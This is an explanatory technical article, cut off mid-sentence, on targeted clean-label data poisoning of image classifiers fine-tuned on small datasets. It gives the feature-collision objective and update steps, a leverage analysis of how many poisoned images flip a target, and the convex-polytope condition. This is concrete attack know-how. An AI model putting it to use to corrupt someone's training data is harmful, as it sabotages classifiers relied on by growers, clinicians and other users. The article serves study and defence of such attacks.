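# Data Poisoning of Image Classifiers Fine-Tuned on Small Datasets

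## Fine-tuning a pretrained image model, and where an attacker can enter

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker adds or alters some of the examples so that the trained model makes errors that serve the attacker. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, which give each picture one label from a fixed list. In one form of the attack that is especially hard to notice, the attacker adds a few slightly altered pictures, all correctly labeled, to the training data. The trained classifier then mislabels a single picture that the attacker chose in advance, and classifies nearly everything else as it would have without them. This works best against classifiers made by fine-tuning an existing network on a small set of new images, which is how many classifiers are made.

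### From a large dataset to a small one

The adaptation starts with pretraining, in which a company or a university group trains a neural network on a large general dataset. The group then publishes the network's weights, the millions of numbers set during training. A network that can distinguish a thousand kinds of object has learned a good deal about edges, textures and shapes, and much of that is useful for other tasks. So a practitioner with a new task removes the network's last layer and keeps the rest, called the *feature extractor*. It is a function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a vector of numbers, the image's *features*. For ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network used throughout the poisoning literature, the vector has 512 entries.

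The practitioner puts a new final layer, the *linear head*, on top of the feature extractor. The head has a weight vector $w_c$ and an offset $b_c$ for each class $c$ of the new task. It computes the score $w_c \cdot f(x) + b_c$ for every class and assigns the image to the class with the highest score. The head's weights start out random, and the practitioner trains them on the *fine-tuning set*, a small collection of labelled images for the new task.

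There are two main ways to do this training. In *frozen fine-tuning* the feature extractor stays as it was and only the head learns:

$$\min_{W,\,b}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(W f(x_i) + b,\ y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the images and labels of the fine-tuning set, $W$ stacks the weight vectors of all classes, and $\ell$ is a loss that grows as the score of the correct class falls relative to the others. In *end-to-end fine-tuning* the practitioner minimises the same sum over the weights inside $f$ as well. For a ResNet-18 with ten classes, this raises the number of trainable parameters from 5,130 to about eleven million.

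With a frozen feature extractor, an image has the same features before and after training, so an attacker with a copy of the extractor can work out in advance where an altered image will lie in feature space. End-to-end fine-tuning changes the features while the head is still learning. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues found that this makes poisoning considerably harder in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018).

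Experiments on all this rely on four public datasets.

- CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, among them frog, ship and truck; 50,000 of the images are for training.
- CIFAR-100 has the same number and size of images, spread over a hundred different classes.
- TinyImageNet has 200 classes with 500 training images each, at 64 by 64 pixels.
- ImageNet, in its usual version, has about 1.3 million training photographs in a thousand classes, and is the standard dataset for pretraining.

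*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum et al., 2021), which introduces a benchmark for comparing poisoning attacks under the same conditions, also reports how much pretraining helps when training data is scarce. The small training set contained the first 250 training images of each CIFAR-10 class, 2,500 in all. A ResNet-18 trained on these images from random weights reached 59.71% test accuracy, and using a feature extractor pretrained on CIFAR-100 raised this to 80.38%, with both figures averaged over ten models. The same architecture trained from scratch on all 50,000 images reached about 95%, so pretraining recovered more than half of the accuracy lost by using the smaller training set. CIFAR-100 is a small dataset for pretraining, and an extractor trained on millions of photographs would probably do better still.

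### What people fine-tune in 2025 and 2026

*Learning Model Representations Using Publicly Available Model Hubs* (Falk, Schürholt and colleagues, 2025) found 17,011 models tagged for image classification on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of machine-learning models. The study then sampled 2,200 vision models, including some for other tasks such as object detection. Transformers, which cut an image into patches and process the patches together, made up 42.0% of the sample, and convolutional networks made up 21.8%. Another 31.4% had names that didn't indicate their architecture. About half of the models appeared to have been trained on some version of ImageNet, and the other half had no information about their training data. Nearly all the founding poisoning experiments attacked convolutional networks, so their success rates describe what is now the smaller of the two families.

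*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) examined the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. The most downloaded was an image model that detects explicit pictures. The dataset named most often in the records is "imagefolder", the generic label that Hugging Face's software gives to a user's own folder of pictures. This suggests that many models are trained on private collections that outsiders cannot inspect. The tasks are often narrow. For example, the public vision transformers named in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (2025) include models for brain MRI scans, cocoa, waste sorting, traffic levels and the condition of stools.

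Companies also sell fine-tuning as a ready-made service. According to the Amazon Web Services (AWS) documentation page *What is Amazon Rekognition Custom Labels?*, the service builds on models already trained on tens of millions of images. Customers add their own, "typically a few hundred images or less", to sort machine parts, for example, or to tell healthy plants from infected ones. The service chooses the learning algorithm automatically. AWS accepts classification datasets with as few as two labels and one image per label.

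Both ways of fine-tuning are in current use. *AgriPath* (2026), a study of crop disease, trains a single linear layer for 65 classes on frozen features from CLIP and SigLIP, two networks pretrained on captioned images. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Self-supervised Vision Backbones Survives Distribution Shift* (2026), a study of recognizing human activity from radar, compares frozen features with end-to-end fine-tuning, and all its experiments ran on a laptop. LoRA, a method between the two, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to each layer. *Bio-inspired fine-tuning for selective transfer learning in image classification* (2026) includes it among its baselines.

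Freezing the extractor is cheaper, but tuning it is sometimes more accurate. *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025), a review, describes head-only training as the simplest and cheapest option, but warns that specialised work such as detecting rare diseases often requires tuning part or all of the extractor. *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (2026) gives a reason in its title: general-purpose features can lose the small details that a diagnosis depends on. An attacker therefore can't assume the extractor will be frozen, though freezing it remains a common choice and the one that suits poisoning best.

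### Targeted clean-label poisoning and its relatives

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a standard vocabulary for attacks on machine learning, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It defines data poisoning as an attack in which the adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying examples. Poisoning is *targeted* if the attacker aims to change the model's answer on a few chosen inputs, and *clean-label* if the attacker cannot control the labels.

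Suppose a growers' cooperative wants a classifier that separates healthy leaves from infected ones. Members send in a few hundred photographs, an expert labels each one, and the cooperative fine-tunes a pretrained network on them. An attacker wants one particular photograph of an infected leaf, the *target image*, to be classified as healthy, so "healthy" is the *poison class*. The attacker takes an ordinary picture of a healthy leaf, the *base image*, changes its pixels slightly and sends it in with the rest. The altered picture is a *poison*. It still shows a healthy leaf, and the expert correctly labels it "healthy". But the alteration has given the poison nearly the same features as the target image (a "feature collision"), so a head trained to classify the poison as healthy is likely to classify the target image as healthy too.

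How small the change has to be is partly a matter of convention. Researchers set a *perturbation bound*, written ε, which is the largest change they allow to any pixel value. Schwarzschild and colleagues chose 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. They were strict because some earlier attacks called "clean-label" had produced pictures with obvious distortions, including a cat that was no longer recognisable, and a human labeller might well have thrown those out.

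Several other attacks have the same aim but require different capabilities. An attacker who could alter the photograph of the infected leaf just before it reaches the classifier would not need poison. The altered photograph would be an *adversarial example*, and NIST calls the attack evasion. Evasion is impossible for an attacker who cannot alter the input. Shafahi and colleagues mention face recognition at a staffed security desk, where a visitor has little chance to alter the image that the camera takes.

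*Label flipping* is a cruder attack in which the attacker submits pictures of infected leaves under the label "healthy", training the model directly on the wrong answer. Vassilev and colleagues consider this effective wherever the attacker controls the labels, so most research on targeted poisoning assumes that the attacker does not control them. In the cooperative, the expert would correct the label.

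In a *backdoor* attack, the attacker teaches the model to react to a trigger, such as a small coloured patch. The attacker puts the patch, or a disguised version of it, into some training images, and the model later gives any picture that bears the patch the label the attacker chose. One backdoor works on any number of pictures, but the attacker has to tamper with both the training data and each test image. A targeted clean-label attack works for only one picture, but the attacker does not need to alter that picture.

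An attacker may also tamper with the pretrained weights before the practitioner downloads them, without touching the fine-tuning set. Vassilev and colleagues class this as model poisoning and describe "latent" backdoors designed to survive when a user retrains the last few layers on clean data. Inspecting the fine-tuning images would not reveal such a backdoor, because the images are clean.

### Ways in, and the threat model

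An attacker can get poisoned images into a fine-tuning set without breaking into any system. Shafahi and colleagues point out that the attacker can leave them on the web and wait for a scraper to collect them. Poisoned images can also enter through user uploads or retraining. AWS, for example, encourages customers to correct their model's mistakes and use the corrected data to train the next version, so a picture that somebody submits for classification may later become a training image.

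Few cases have been documented, and none of those that Vassilev and colleagues list involves an image classifier. They cite Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users corrupted within a day in 2016, attempts to mislead Gmail's spam filter with millions of emails, and the submission of doctored ransomware samples to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service. All three systems kept learning from whatever the public sent them. Attackers cannot use this route against a company that fine-tunes once, on photographs it took itself. Still, data poisoning was the most feared attack on machine learning in a 2020 industry survey of 28 organisations, cited by Schwarzschild and colleagues.

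A *threat model* is a set of assumptions about what an attacker can and cannot do. The threat model for targeted clean-label poisoning of a fine-tuned classifier has five conditions.

1. The pretrained network is honest. Nobody has tampered with its weights or its training data.
2. The attacker controls a few images in the fine-tuning set. The CIFAR-10 benchmark allows 25 out of 2,500. In the version of Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, the attacker knows nothing about the rest of the set.
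3. The attacker does not control the labels. Each poison has to look enough like its base image to earn the label of the poison class.
4. The target image reaches the classifier unaltered. The attacker does have a copy of it while making the poisons.
5. Overall accuracy must not visibly drop.

The last condition keeps the victim from noticing the attack. Testing on clean held-out images will reveal an attack that severely reduces overall accuracy, but one wrong answer among thousands barely changes the result. In an experiment by Shafahi and colleagues with photographs of dogs and fish, test accuracy was 99.5% before poisoning and fell by 0.2% on average. Attacks are therefore usually measured by their *attack success rate*, the share of trials in which the model assigns the target image to the poison class. Each trial consists of making the poisons, fine-tuning the model and classifying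 one target. The benchmark uses 100 trials for most of its results, with randomly chosen target and base images.

Whether such an attack succeeds in practice also depends on the victim's training, the attacker's knowledge and the data. The victim's model has to *overfit*, meaning that it fits the fine-tuning set so closely that it predicts the given label even for an image that is out of place among its neighbours.

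The attacker has to know something about the feature extractor. In the *white-box* setting the attacker has the victim's exact extractor, in the *grey-box* setting only its architecture, and in the *black-box* setting neither. An attacker without the real extractor makes the poisons on a *substitute model*, a network trained or downloaded to stand in for it. (NIST uses "white-box" more strictly, for an attacker who knows the training data too.)

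Fine-tuning in the ordinary sense uses images that were not in the pretraining dataset, as when a network pretrained on ImageNet is fine-tuned on leaf photographs. However, several of the best-known attacks owe their reputation to experiments in which the fine-tuning images came from the pretraining dataset.

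## Why one poisoned image can be enough

The argument that one poison can change the label of a target image has three premises.

1. An attacker can move a base image's features onto those of the target image while changing its pixels so little that it looks the same.
2. The head learns to give the poison the label that came with it, even though the poison's neighbours in feature space have a different label.
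3. The target lies so close to the poison in feature space that the head gives both the same label.

Experiments that predate the first attacks of this kind support the claim about pixels and features. Whether the head shifts far enough depends largely on the numbers of training images and features, and a short calculation shows how.

### Changing the features without changing the picture

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, took pairs of unrelated photographs and tried to alter one in each pair so that its features matched the other's. They limited the change to each pixel value, usually to 10 on the scale from 0 to 255. Most of their tests used Caffenet, a convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet, whose last layer before the class scores has 4,096 features. With a limit of 10, the alterations cut the distance between the two feature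 vectors to 12% of its original value on average, compared with 32% for a limit of 5 and 7% for a limit of 15. Caffenet then gave the altered photograph the class of the other photograph in 95 of 100 random pairs.

Part of the reason is that the search has many more numbers to adjust than to match, since Caffenet takes in 154,587 pixel values and puts out 4,096 features. Tiny changes to many pixels can also add up to a large change in a feature. But this can't be the whole explanation, because when Sabour and colleagues replaced the network with its best linear approximation around the starting photograph, the search never got the distance below about 80%. The search did just as well on a Caffenet with random orthonormal weights, so training doesn't explain it either.

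Two of the method's failures matter for poisoning. It was unreliable on low-resolution images, where the attacker has fewer pixels to change (a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 pixel values). It also often stalled on the 4,096 features of a Caffenet already fine-tuned on a narrow collection of photographs sorted by style. Sabour and colleagues suspected that the fine-tuning had distorted the features and made distances between them less meaningful.

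Newer extractors have the same weakness. *Unaligning Everything* (2024) uses gradients to alter an image so that its CLIP features match any chosen vector, including CLIP's vector for an unrelated phrase.

### The feature-collision objective

Shafahi and colleagues turned this property into a training-set attack. Write $x_t$ for the target image, $x_b$ for the base image and $f$ for the feature extractor. The poison $x_p$ is the image that solves

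$$x_p = \arg\min_x\ \|f(x) - f(x_t)\|_2^2 \;+\; \beta\,\|x - x_b\|_2^2$$

The term $\|f(x) - f(x_t)\|_2^2$ is the squared distance between the features of the candidate image and those of the target. Making it small produces the *feature collision*. The term $\|x - x_b\|_2^2$ is the squared distance from the base image in pixels. It keeps the candidate looking like the base class, so that an honest labeller gives it the label the attacker wants. The constant $\beta$ weights the second term relative to the first. If $\beta$ is too large, the poison stays where the base image was in feature space and has no effect, and if it is too small, the image may be visibly damaged.

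The search starts at the base image and alternates between two steps. One moves the pixels a short way in the direction that most reduces the feature distance:

$$\hat{x} = x - \eta\,\nabla_x \|f(x) - f(x_t)\|_2^2$$

The other pulls the result back towards the base image by taking a weighted average of the two:

$$x \leftarrow \frac{\hat{x} + \eta\beta\,x_b}{1 + \eta\beta}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. Shafahi and colleagues stopped after 1,000 rounds, or earlier if the poison came within 3 units of the target in feature space. They chose 3 because it was the smallest distance between any two of their training images. They also lowered $\beta$ for larger base images and found that high-resolution bases needed fewer rounds.

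A penalty on total pixel distance can still let individual pixels change a lot. In a variant, the attacker drops the penalty, minimises only the feature distance, and clips each pixel to within ε of the base image after every step. Sabour and colleagues had already solved nearly the same problem. The new part is putting the resulting image into somebody else's training set with a correct label.

The attacker needs $f$ but not the victim's other training images, because the objective doesn't involve them. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) describes feature collision as reliable in the white-box setting, then looks for an attack that still works when the attacker's extractor differs from the victim's.

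### How an extra image changes a linear head

Practitioners usually train the head with a logistic or softmax loss, which has no closed-form solution for the final weights. Ridge regression does have one, so the illustration below uses it to calculate how one added image changes the weights. The calculation applies a textbook identity to an idealised victim model and is not a published result about image classifiers.

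Let $X$ be the matrix whose $n$ rows are the feature vectors of the clean images, each with $d$ entries. Let $\mathbf{y}$ hold their labels: −1 for the target's true class and +1 for the poison class. Ridge regression picks the weight vector $w$ that minimises $\|Xw - \mathbf{y}\|^2 + \lambda\|w\|^2$, where $\lambda$ penalises large weights. The solution is

$$w = A^{-1}X^\top \mathbf{y}, \qquad A = X^\top X + \lambda I$$

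The target's features are $t = f(x_t)$. The head gives the target the score $s = t^\top w$, and the sign of $s$ determines the class.

Now the attacker adds $k$ poisons whose features equal $t$ exactly, each with label $y_p$. Every poison adds $t\,t^\top$ to $A$ and $y_p\,t$ to $X^\top\mathbf{y}$, so the new weights are

$$w' = (A + k\,t\,t^\top)^{-1}(X^\top\mathbf{y} + k\,y_p\,t)$$

The Sherman–Morrison formula gives the inverse of a matrix after a change of this form:

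$$(A + k\,t\,t^\top)^{-1} = A^{-1} - \frac{k\,A^{-1}t\,t^\top A^{-1}}{1 + k\,a}, \qquad a = t^\top A^{-1} t$$

Multiplying on the left by $t^\top$ leaves $t^\top A^{-1}/(1 + ka)$. The target's new score is therefore

$$s' = t^\top w' = \frac{s + k\,a\,y_p}{1 + k\,a}$$

This is a weighted average of the old score, with weight 1, and the poison's label, with weight $ka$. If the clean head gives the target a score of −1 and the poisons have the label +1, the new score is $(ka - 1)/(ka + 1)$, and the predicted label flips once $ka$ exceeds 1. A target with a clean score of −0.5 is closer to the boundary, so half as many poisons will flip it.

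Whether one poison is enough therefore depends entirely on $a$, which is closely related to what statisticians call *leverage*. Leverage measures how far a data point lies from the bulk of the others, and hence how strongly the fitted model follows that point. If $h$ is the leverage of a single poison in the enlarged training set, then $a = h/(1-h)$, a ratio that *Influence Sketching* (2016) discusses as an alternative definition of leverage. One poison is enough when $h$ is above one half.

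### From the formula to a number of images

Suppose the features are uncorrelated, with mean zero and unit variance, that $n$ is well above $d$, and that $\lambda$ is negligible. Then $X^\top X$ is close to $n$ times the identity matrix, $t^\top t$ is close to $d$, and

$$a \approx \frac{d}{n}$$

The attacker needs more than $n/d$ poisons, where $n$ is the number of training images and $d$ is the number of features. A ResNet-18 has 512 features, so the attacker needs at least 98 poisons against the full CIFAR-10 training set of 50,000 images, but only 5 against the small set of 2,500.

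The required share of poisoned images is about $1/d$, or 0.2%, in both cases, so a small fine-tuning set doesn't make the head more sensitive to a given percentage of poison. But 0.2% of a small set is only a handful of pictures, which one person can submit.

The estimate $d/n$ is too low when $n$ is not much larger than $d$. With normally distributed features and no regularisation, the exact average of $a$ is $d/(n-d-1)$. The table compares the two values for a target with a clean score of −1.

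| Clean images, n | Features, d | Poisons needed, with a = d/n | Poisons needed, with a = d/(n − d − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 512 | 98 | 97 |
| 10,000 | 512 | 20 | 19 |
| 2,500 | 512 | 5 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 512 | 2 | 1 |
| 2,700 | 2,048 | 2 | 1 |

When there are fewer images than features, weighted sums of the $n$ training vectors can produce only some of the vectors in feature space (their *span*), and a new image's feature vector will almost always have a part outside that span. Call this part of the target's features $t_\perp$. The clean images provide no information about this direction, so only the penalty $\lambda$ limits changes to the weights along it. As a result, $a$ is at least $\|t_\perp\|^2/\lambda$, which grows without limit as $\lambda$ goes to zero. The weight on the poison's label then far exceeds the weight on the old score, and the target's score approaches +1 with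 a single poison.

The poison doesn't have to hit the target exactly. Let $p_\perp$ be the part of the poison's features outside the span, and suppose the clean head scores both poison and target at −1. As $\lambda$ goes to zero, one poison flips the target exactly when

$$\|p_\perp - t_\perp\| < \|t_\perp\|$$

The poison must be closer to the target than the target is to the span of the training data. This condition specifies how "close" the premise requires them to be. A rough match is therefore enough for an unusual target, far from anything the training images can reproduce, but a target that closely resembles a mixture of training images requires a precise one.

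The same calculation explains why poisoning can leave overall accuracy largely intact. In this limit, the poison changes $w$ only along $p_\perp$, which is at right angles to every clean training image, so the scores of those images do not change. The scores of other test images change in proportion to how much of $p_\perp$ they contain.

### Where the illustration departs from practice

Real features are strongly correlated and vary very little along many directions in feature space. Without regularisation, this makes little difference to the average, as long as the target comes from the same population as the training images. With some regularisation, the low-variance directions contribute almost nothing to $a$. The effective $d$ is then smaller than the length of the feature vector, and the attacker needs more poisons than the table shows.

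The squared loss is also unusual for classification. It penalises a score of +3 for an image labelled +1, whereas the logistic loss keeps falling as the score rises. Under logistic loss, an image that the head already classifies correctly and with confidence therefore has little influence on the head's weights, while a misclassified image has a lot. This should make a poisoned image more effective, because it starts out on the wrong side of the boundary.

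Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that when a linear boundary can separate the classes, gradient descent on the logistic loss without regularisation turns the head towards the boundary with the largest *margin*, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training image. For an exact collision, the result is the same as for ridge regression with fewer images than features, because any boundary that puts the poison on the side of the poison class puts the target there too. For a near miss, the largest-margin boundary is certain to put the target on that side if the target is closer to the poison than the width of the margin. But they also showed that convergence is extremely slow, so a head that trains for only a few epochs may stop well short of this boundary. Whether real victims train for long enough depends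 on their settings.

Finally, the calculation applies only to frozen fine-tuning, in which the features of the poison and the target cannot move apart during training.

Two published analyses cover related cases, both of them backdoor attacks. *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (2025) analyses a similar regression with labels −1 and +1, but its poisons all share one added pattern, which the attacker also adds to the test input. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that one training example can be enough even if the attacker has never seen the victim's other data. It also proves that, if the poison points in a direction in which the clean data has no component, the poisoned linear model gives the same outputs on clean data as the unpoisoned one. However, its guarantee for linear classifiers requires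 a poison vector whose length grows with the size of the training set, and the paper does not consider whether anyone would notice it. A clean-label attacker cannot choose the poison so freely, since it must look ordinary and land next to one given target.

### One poison among 1,801 photographs

The experiment that made the one-poison attack well known used InceptionV3, a convolutional network with 2,048 features. Shafahi and colleagues froze the network's feature extractor and trained a new head to tell dogs from fish, using 900 ImageNet photographs of each. They removed any test image that also appeared in the training set, because an attacker could otherwise use the same picture as both base and target. The remaining test set had 698 dogs and 401 fish.

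Each of these 1,099 images served as the target once. For each one, the experimenters took a base image of the other class from the test set, made one poison from it, added the poison to the 1,800 clean images, and trained a head from random weights for 100 epochs. The attack succeeded in all 1,099 trials. The poisoned heads assigned the wrong class a median probability of 99.6%, and test accuracy fell by at most 0.4 percentage points.

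Shafahi and colleagues measured the angle between the weight vectors of the clean and the poisoned heads. The decision boundary had rotated by 23 degrees on average, with most of the rotation in the first epoch. The ridge model shows how such a large rotation can cause only a small loss of accuracy, because the boundary turns in a direction in which the training images do not vary. With fewer images than features, the change to the weights is perpendicular to the old weight vector, and a rotation of 23 degrees means that the change is about 0.42 times as long as that vector.

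The success rate was still 100% when no pixel value differed from the base image by more than 2, a quarter of the limit in the CIFAR-10 benchmark.

All 1,099 trials share one extractor, one clean training set and one pair of very different classes. They show that the attack works on nearly every target in this setting, but not that it works in general. The attacker also had the victim's exact extractor, and the dog and fish images came from ImageNet, the dataset used to pretrain InceptionV3.

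### The influence-function attack

Shafahi and colleagues compare their 100% success rate with the 57% that an earlier attack achieved on the same task with the same network. That attack comes from *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017), which is mainly about explaining a model's predictions by finding the training examples responsible for them, without retraining the model once for every example left out.

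An *influence function* estimates this from derivatives. Let $g_z$ be the gradient of the loss on a training example $z$ with respect to the model's weights, $g_t$ the same gradient for a test image, and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. If $z$ receives slightly more weight in training, the loss on the test image changes at the rate

$$-\,g_t^\top H^{-1} g_z$$

The vector $H^{-1}g_z$ describes how the weights move, up to sign. The training loss has large second derivatives in directions where the other training examples strongly constrain the weights, and the inverse shrinks movement in those directions. Multiplying by $g_t$ converts this movement into a change in the loss on the test image.

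To turn this into an attack, Koh and Liang took the derivative of $g_z$ with respect to the pixels of $z$. This gives the direction to change each pixel of a training image to raise the loss on the target. They changed the pixels a little, retrained the head, recalculated the derivatives and repeated this 100 times.

The clean network classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. Koh and Liang targeted each of the 591 separately and, by altering one of the 1,800 training images, flipped the predictions for 335 of them, or 57%. With two altered images per target they flipped 77%, and with ten they flipped all but one. A single altered image also flipped the predictions for 16 of 30 photographs of Koh's dog at once.

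The 57% and 100% figures come from different setups, so they can't be compared directly. Koh and Liang altered a picture that was already in the training set, while Shafahi and colleagues added a new one. The pixel limits also differed. Shafahi and colleagues say the earlier work used the same limit as theirs, 2 levels out of 255, but Koh and Liang describe a stricter rule, under which the altered image had to keep the same 8-bit representation as the original. Their changes were smaller than the rounding in an ordinary image file and would disappear if the attacker saved the picture as one. This makes the 57% a more striking demonstration of the head's sensitivity, but makes the attack less useful to someone who has to upload a file. Unlike feature collision, the influence method also requires the victim's training set.

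The two methods exploit the same weakness, as the ridge model shows. In that model, $H$ is proportional to $A$, and the influence method predicts that $k$ poisons at $t$ will shift the target's score by $ka(y_p - s)$. The exact shift is this amount divided by $1 + ka$. The prediction is accurate while $ka$ is small, but at $ka = 1$, where the label is about to flip, it is twice the true shift. Frequent retraining, as in Koh and Liang's procedure, limits the effect of such errors.

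Koh and Liang noticed that their attack moved the training image in a direction of low variance, so that the model overfitted in that direction. They expected attacks to become harder with more training examples. Both points fit the behaviour of $a$. They also compared how far the image moved with the average distance between an image and the centre of its class. The image moved less than 1% of that distance in pixel space, but about the full distance in Inception's feature space.

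In *Infusion*, a recent successor, Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026) used a larger training set and no frozen extractor. They trained a small residual network on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, altered the 100 with the most influence on a chosen target, and retrained the network for one epoch. Over 2,000 trials, the share in which the network ranked the attacker's chosen class first rose from 10% to 37%. The share starts at 10% because the ten classes tried for each image include the correct one. The 100 altered images had less effect than one did against the frozen head, but the experiments differ in too many other ways for the size of the training set to be the full explanation.

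### When overfitting is certain

Shafahi and colleagues warn against expecting 100% success in general. They attribute the 100% success in their experiment to the head having 2,048 weights to fit 1,801 examples. They argue that, as long as no image appears twice, the equations for the weights have more unknowns than constraints, so the head is certain to overfit all of the training data.

The explanation is sound for their experiment, but requiring only that no images are duplicates is too weak in general. The equations $Xw = \mathbf{y}$ have a solution for every set of labels exactly when the rows of $X$ are *linearly independent*, meaning that no image's feature vector is a weighted sum of the others. For example, suppose two images with different features $u$ and $v$ have the label +1, and a third has features exactly halfway between them and the label −1. A linear head's score at the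 midpoint is the average of its scores at $u$ and $v$, so it is positive whenever both of those are. The head therefore cannot fit all three labels, however many features there are.

Such an exact coincidence is unlikely when there are fewer photographs than features. It did not arise here, since after 100 epochs the training loss was below 0.00001 and the head classified every training image correctly. Near-coincidences are a more practical concern. If the poison's features are almost a weighted sum of the other images' features, the head can fit the poison's label only with very large weights, which regularisation or a short training run would prevent.

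In a further experiment, Shafahi and colleagues added 900 cat images, which brought the training set to 2,700 clean images in three classes. The classifier's accuracy was 96.4%, and a single poisoned image was still enough for each of the 100 targets they tried. They explain this by noting that the head has 2,048 weights per class, or 6,144 in all, which is more than the number of training images. They also suggest that extra classes help the attacker by adding weights.

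That count is misleading because each new class adds not only a weight vector but also one more score to fit for every image. The midpoint example fails with three classes just as it does with two. With 2,700 images and 2,048 features, the feature vectors cannot be linearly independent, so there are some labellings the head cannot fit.

The attack worked anyway because the victim has only one labelling to fit, and nearly all of it is easy to fit. Two classes are separable if no weighted average of the feature vectors in one class equals a weighted average of those in the other (using positive weights that sum to one). Dogs, cats and fish already form well-separated groups in the features of InceptionV3, so the poison is the only point that is hard to fit. This agrees with the finer estimate in the table, where $a$ is about 3.1 for 2,700 images and 2,048 features, and one poison is enough.

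By the same estimate, one poison is enough until the clean images outnumber the features by about two to one, which happens at roughly 4,100 images for InceptionV3 and 1,000 for ResNet-18. With 2,500 fine-tuning images and ResNet-18 features, the attacker therefore needs several poisons, even with a perfect collision.

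## Surrounding the target with several poisons

An attack with a single poison depends on the poison's features closely matching the target's. A near match may not be enough when many clean images constrain the head, and a match in the attacker's feature extractor may not hold in the victim's. Later attacks therefore place several poisons around the target in feature space, so that no single poison has to match it.

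### Why closeness is not enough

A linear head can separate a target from the nearest poison. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, by Zhu, Huang and colleagues, gives a two-dimensional example in which two poisons are closer to the target than any other training point, but the best linear boundary passes between them and the target. The classifier gives the poisons the label the attacker wants and still labels the target correctly.

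An exact collision would close the gap, but the attacker can only arrange one in a network they have. Two networks trained on the same images learn different features, so a poison that lands on the target in one may land some distance from it in the other. The attacker could try to make each poison collide with the target in many networks at once, but every extra network adds hundreds or thousands of numbers to match, and Zhu and colleagues found that the search then often produces poisons in which the target is visible. When they altered pictures of hooks to collide with a picture of a fish, one poison showed the fish's tail and another showed almost the whole fish, which a human labeller would probably notice.

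### The convex-hull condition

The *convex hull* of a set of points contains every weighted average of them, with weights that are not negative and add up to one. The hull of two points is the line segment between them, and the hull of three is a filled triangle. Zhu and colleagues proved that the hull is exactly the region an attacker needs. Let $p_1, \dots, p_k$ be the features of the poisons and $t$ the features of the target. Every linear classifier that gives all the poisons the label $\ell$ also gives the target the label $\ell$ if and only if

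$$t = \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j\,p_j, \qquad c_j \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j = 1$$

To prove that the condition is sufficient, we compare $\ell$ with any other class $i$. The score of $\ell$ minus the score of $i$ is $D(z) = v \cdot z + d$, where $v$ is the difference between the two weight vectors and $d$ is the difference between the two offsets. Since the classifier gives every poison the label $\ell$, each $D(p_j)$ is positive. The weights $c_j$ add up to one, so $D(t) = \sum_j c_j D(p_j)$, which is also positive. This holds for every class $i$ other than $\ell$, so the classifier gives the target the label $\ell$.

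To prove that it is necessary, suppose that $t$ lies outside the hull, and let $u$ be the point of the hull closest to $t$. Put the boundary halfway between $t$ and $u$, at right angles to the line joining them:

$$D(z) = (u - t) \cdot \left(z - \tfrac{u + t}{2}\right)$$

At the target, $D(t) = -\tfrac12\|u-t\|^2$, which is negative. At a poison, $D(p_j) = (u-t)\cdot(p_j-u) + \tfrac12\|u-t\|^2$. The term $(u-t)\cdot(p_j-u)$ can't be negative. If it were negative, a short step from $u$ towards $p_j$ would stay inside the hull and land closer to $t$, but $u$ is already the closest point. So $D$ is positive at every poison, and this classifier separates all of them from the target.

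In two dimensions, put the target at $(0, 0)$ and try three pairs of poisons.

| Poisons | Distance from the target | A score that is positive at both poisons and negative at the target |
|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.1) and (0.2, −0.1) | 0.22 each | x − 0.1 |
| (3, 1) and (−3, −1) | 3.16 each | none exists |
| (3, 1.2) and (−3, −0.8) | 3.23 and 3.10 | y − x/3 − 0.1 |

The poisons at $(3, 1)$ and $(-3, -1)$ are fourteen times as far from the target as the pair in the top row, but they still guarantee the attacker's label because the target is their midpoint. Moving both up by 0.2 removes the guarantee, since the segment between them no longer passes through the target. The hull of a single poison is one point, so the label is guaranteed only if the poison coincides exactly with the target.

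A near miss can still succeed. Write $r = t - \sum_j c_j p_j$ for the part of the target that the weighted average fails to reproduce. Then $D(t) = \sum_j c_j D(p_j) + v \cdot r$, and the target gets the poison class whenever, for every other class,

$$\|r\| < \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j\,\frac{D(p_j)}{\|v\|}$$

The fraction on the right is the distance of poison $j$ from the boundary. The attack therefore works if the target's distance from the weighted average of the poisons is less than the poisons' average distance from the boundary.

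The proposition assumes that the trained head gives every poison its assigned label, which may not hold for every victim. When Aghakhani and colleagues placed five poisons among 500 fine-tuning images, the victims gave only about 84% of the poisons their assigned labels. In most failed attacks, the fine-tuning set contained clean images of the target's true class so close to the target that the head assigned that class to the target and often to some of the poisons. In the inequality, a poison on the wrong side of the boundary has a negative distance. If five poisons are equally far from the boundary and have equal weights, the average stays positive with one or two of them on the wrong side. If they are equally far but one has more than half the weight, the average becomes negative when that poison alone is on the wrong side.

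### Searching for the poisons and the weights together

A shape with flat sides that is the convex hull of finitely many points is called a *convex polytope*, and Zhu and colleagues named their attack after it. The attacker trains $m$ substitute models with feature extractors $f^{(1)}, \dots, f^{(m)}$ and solves

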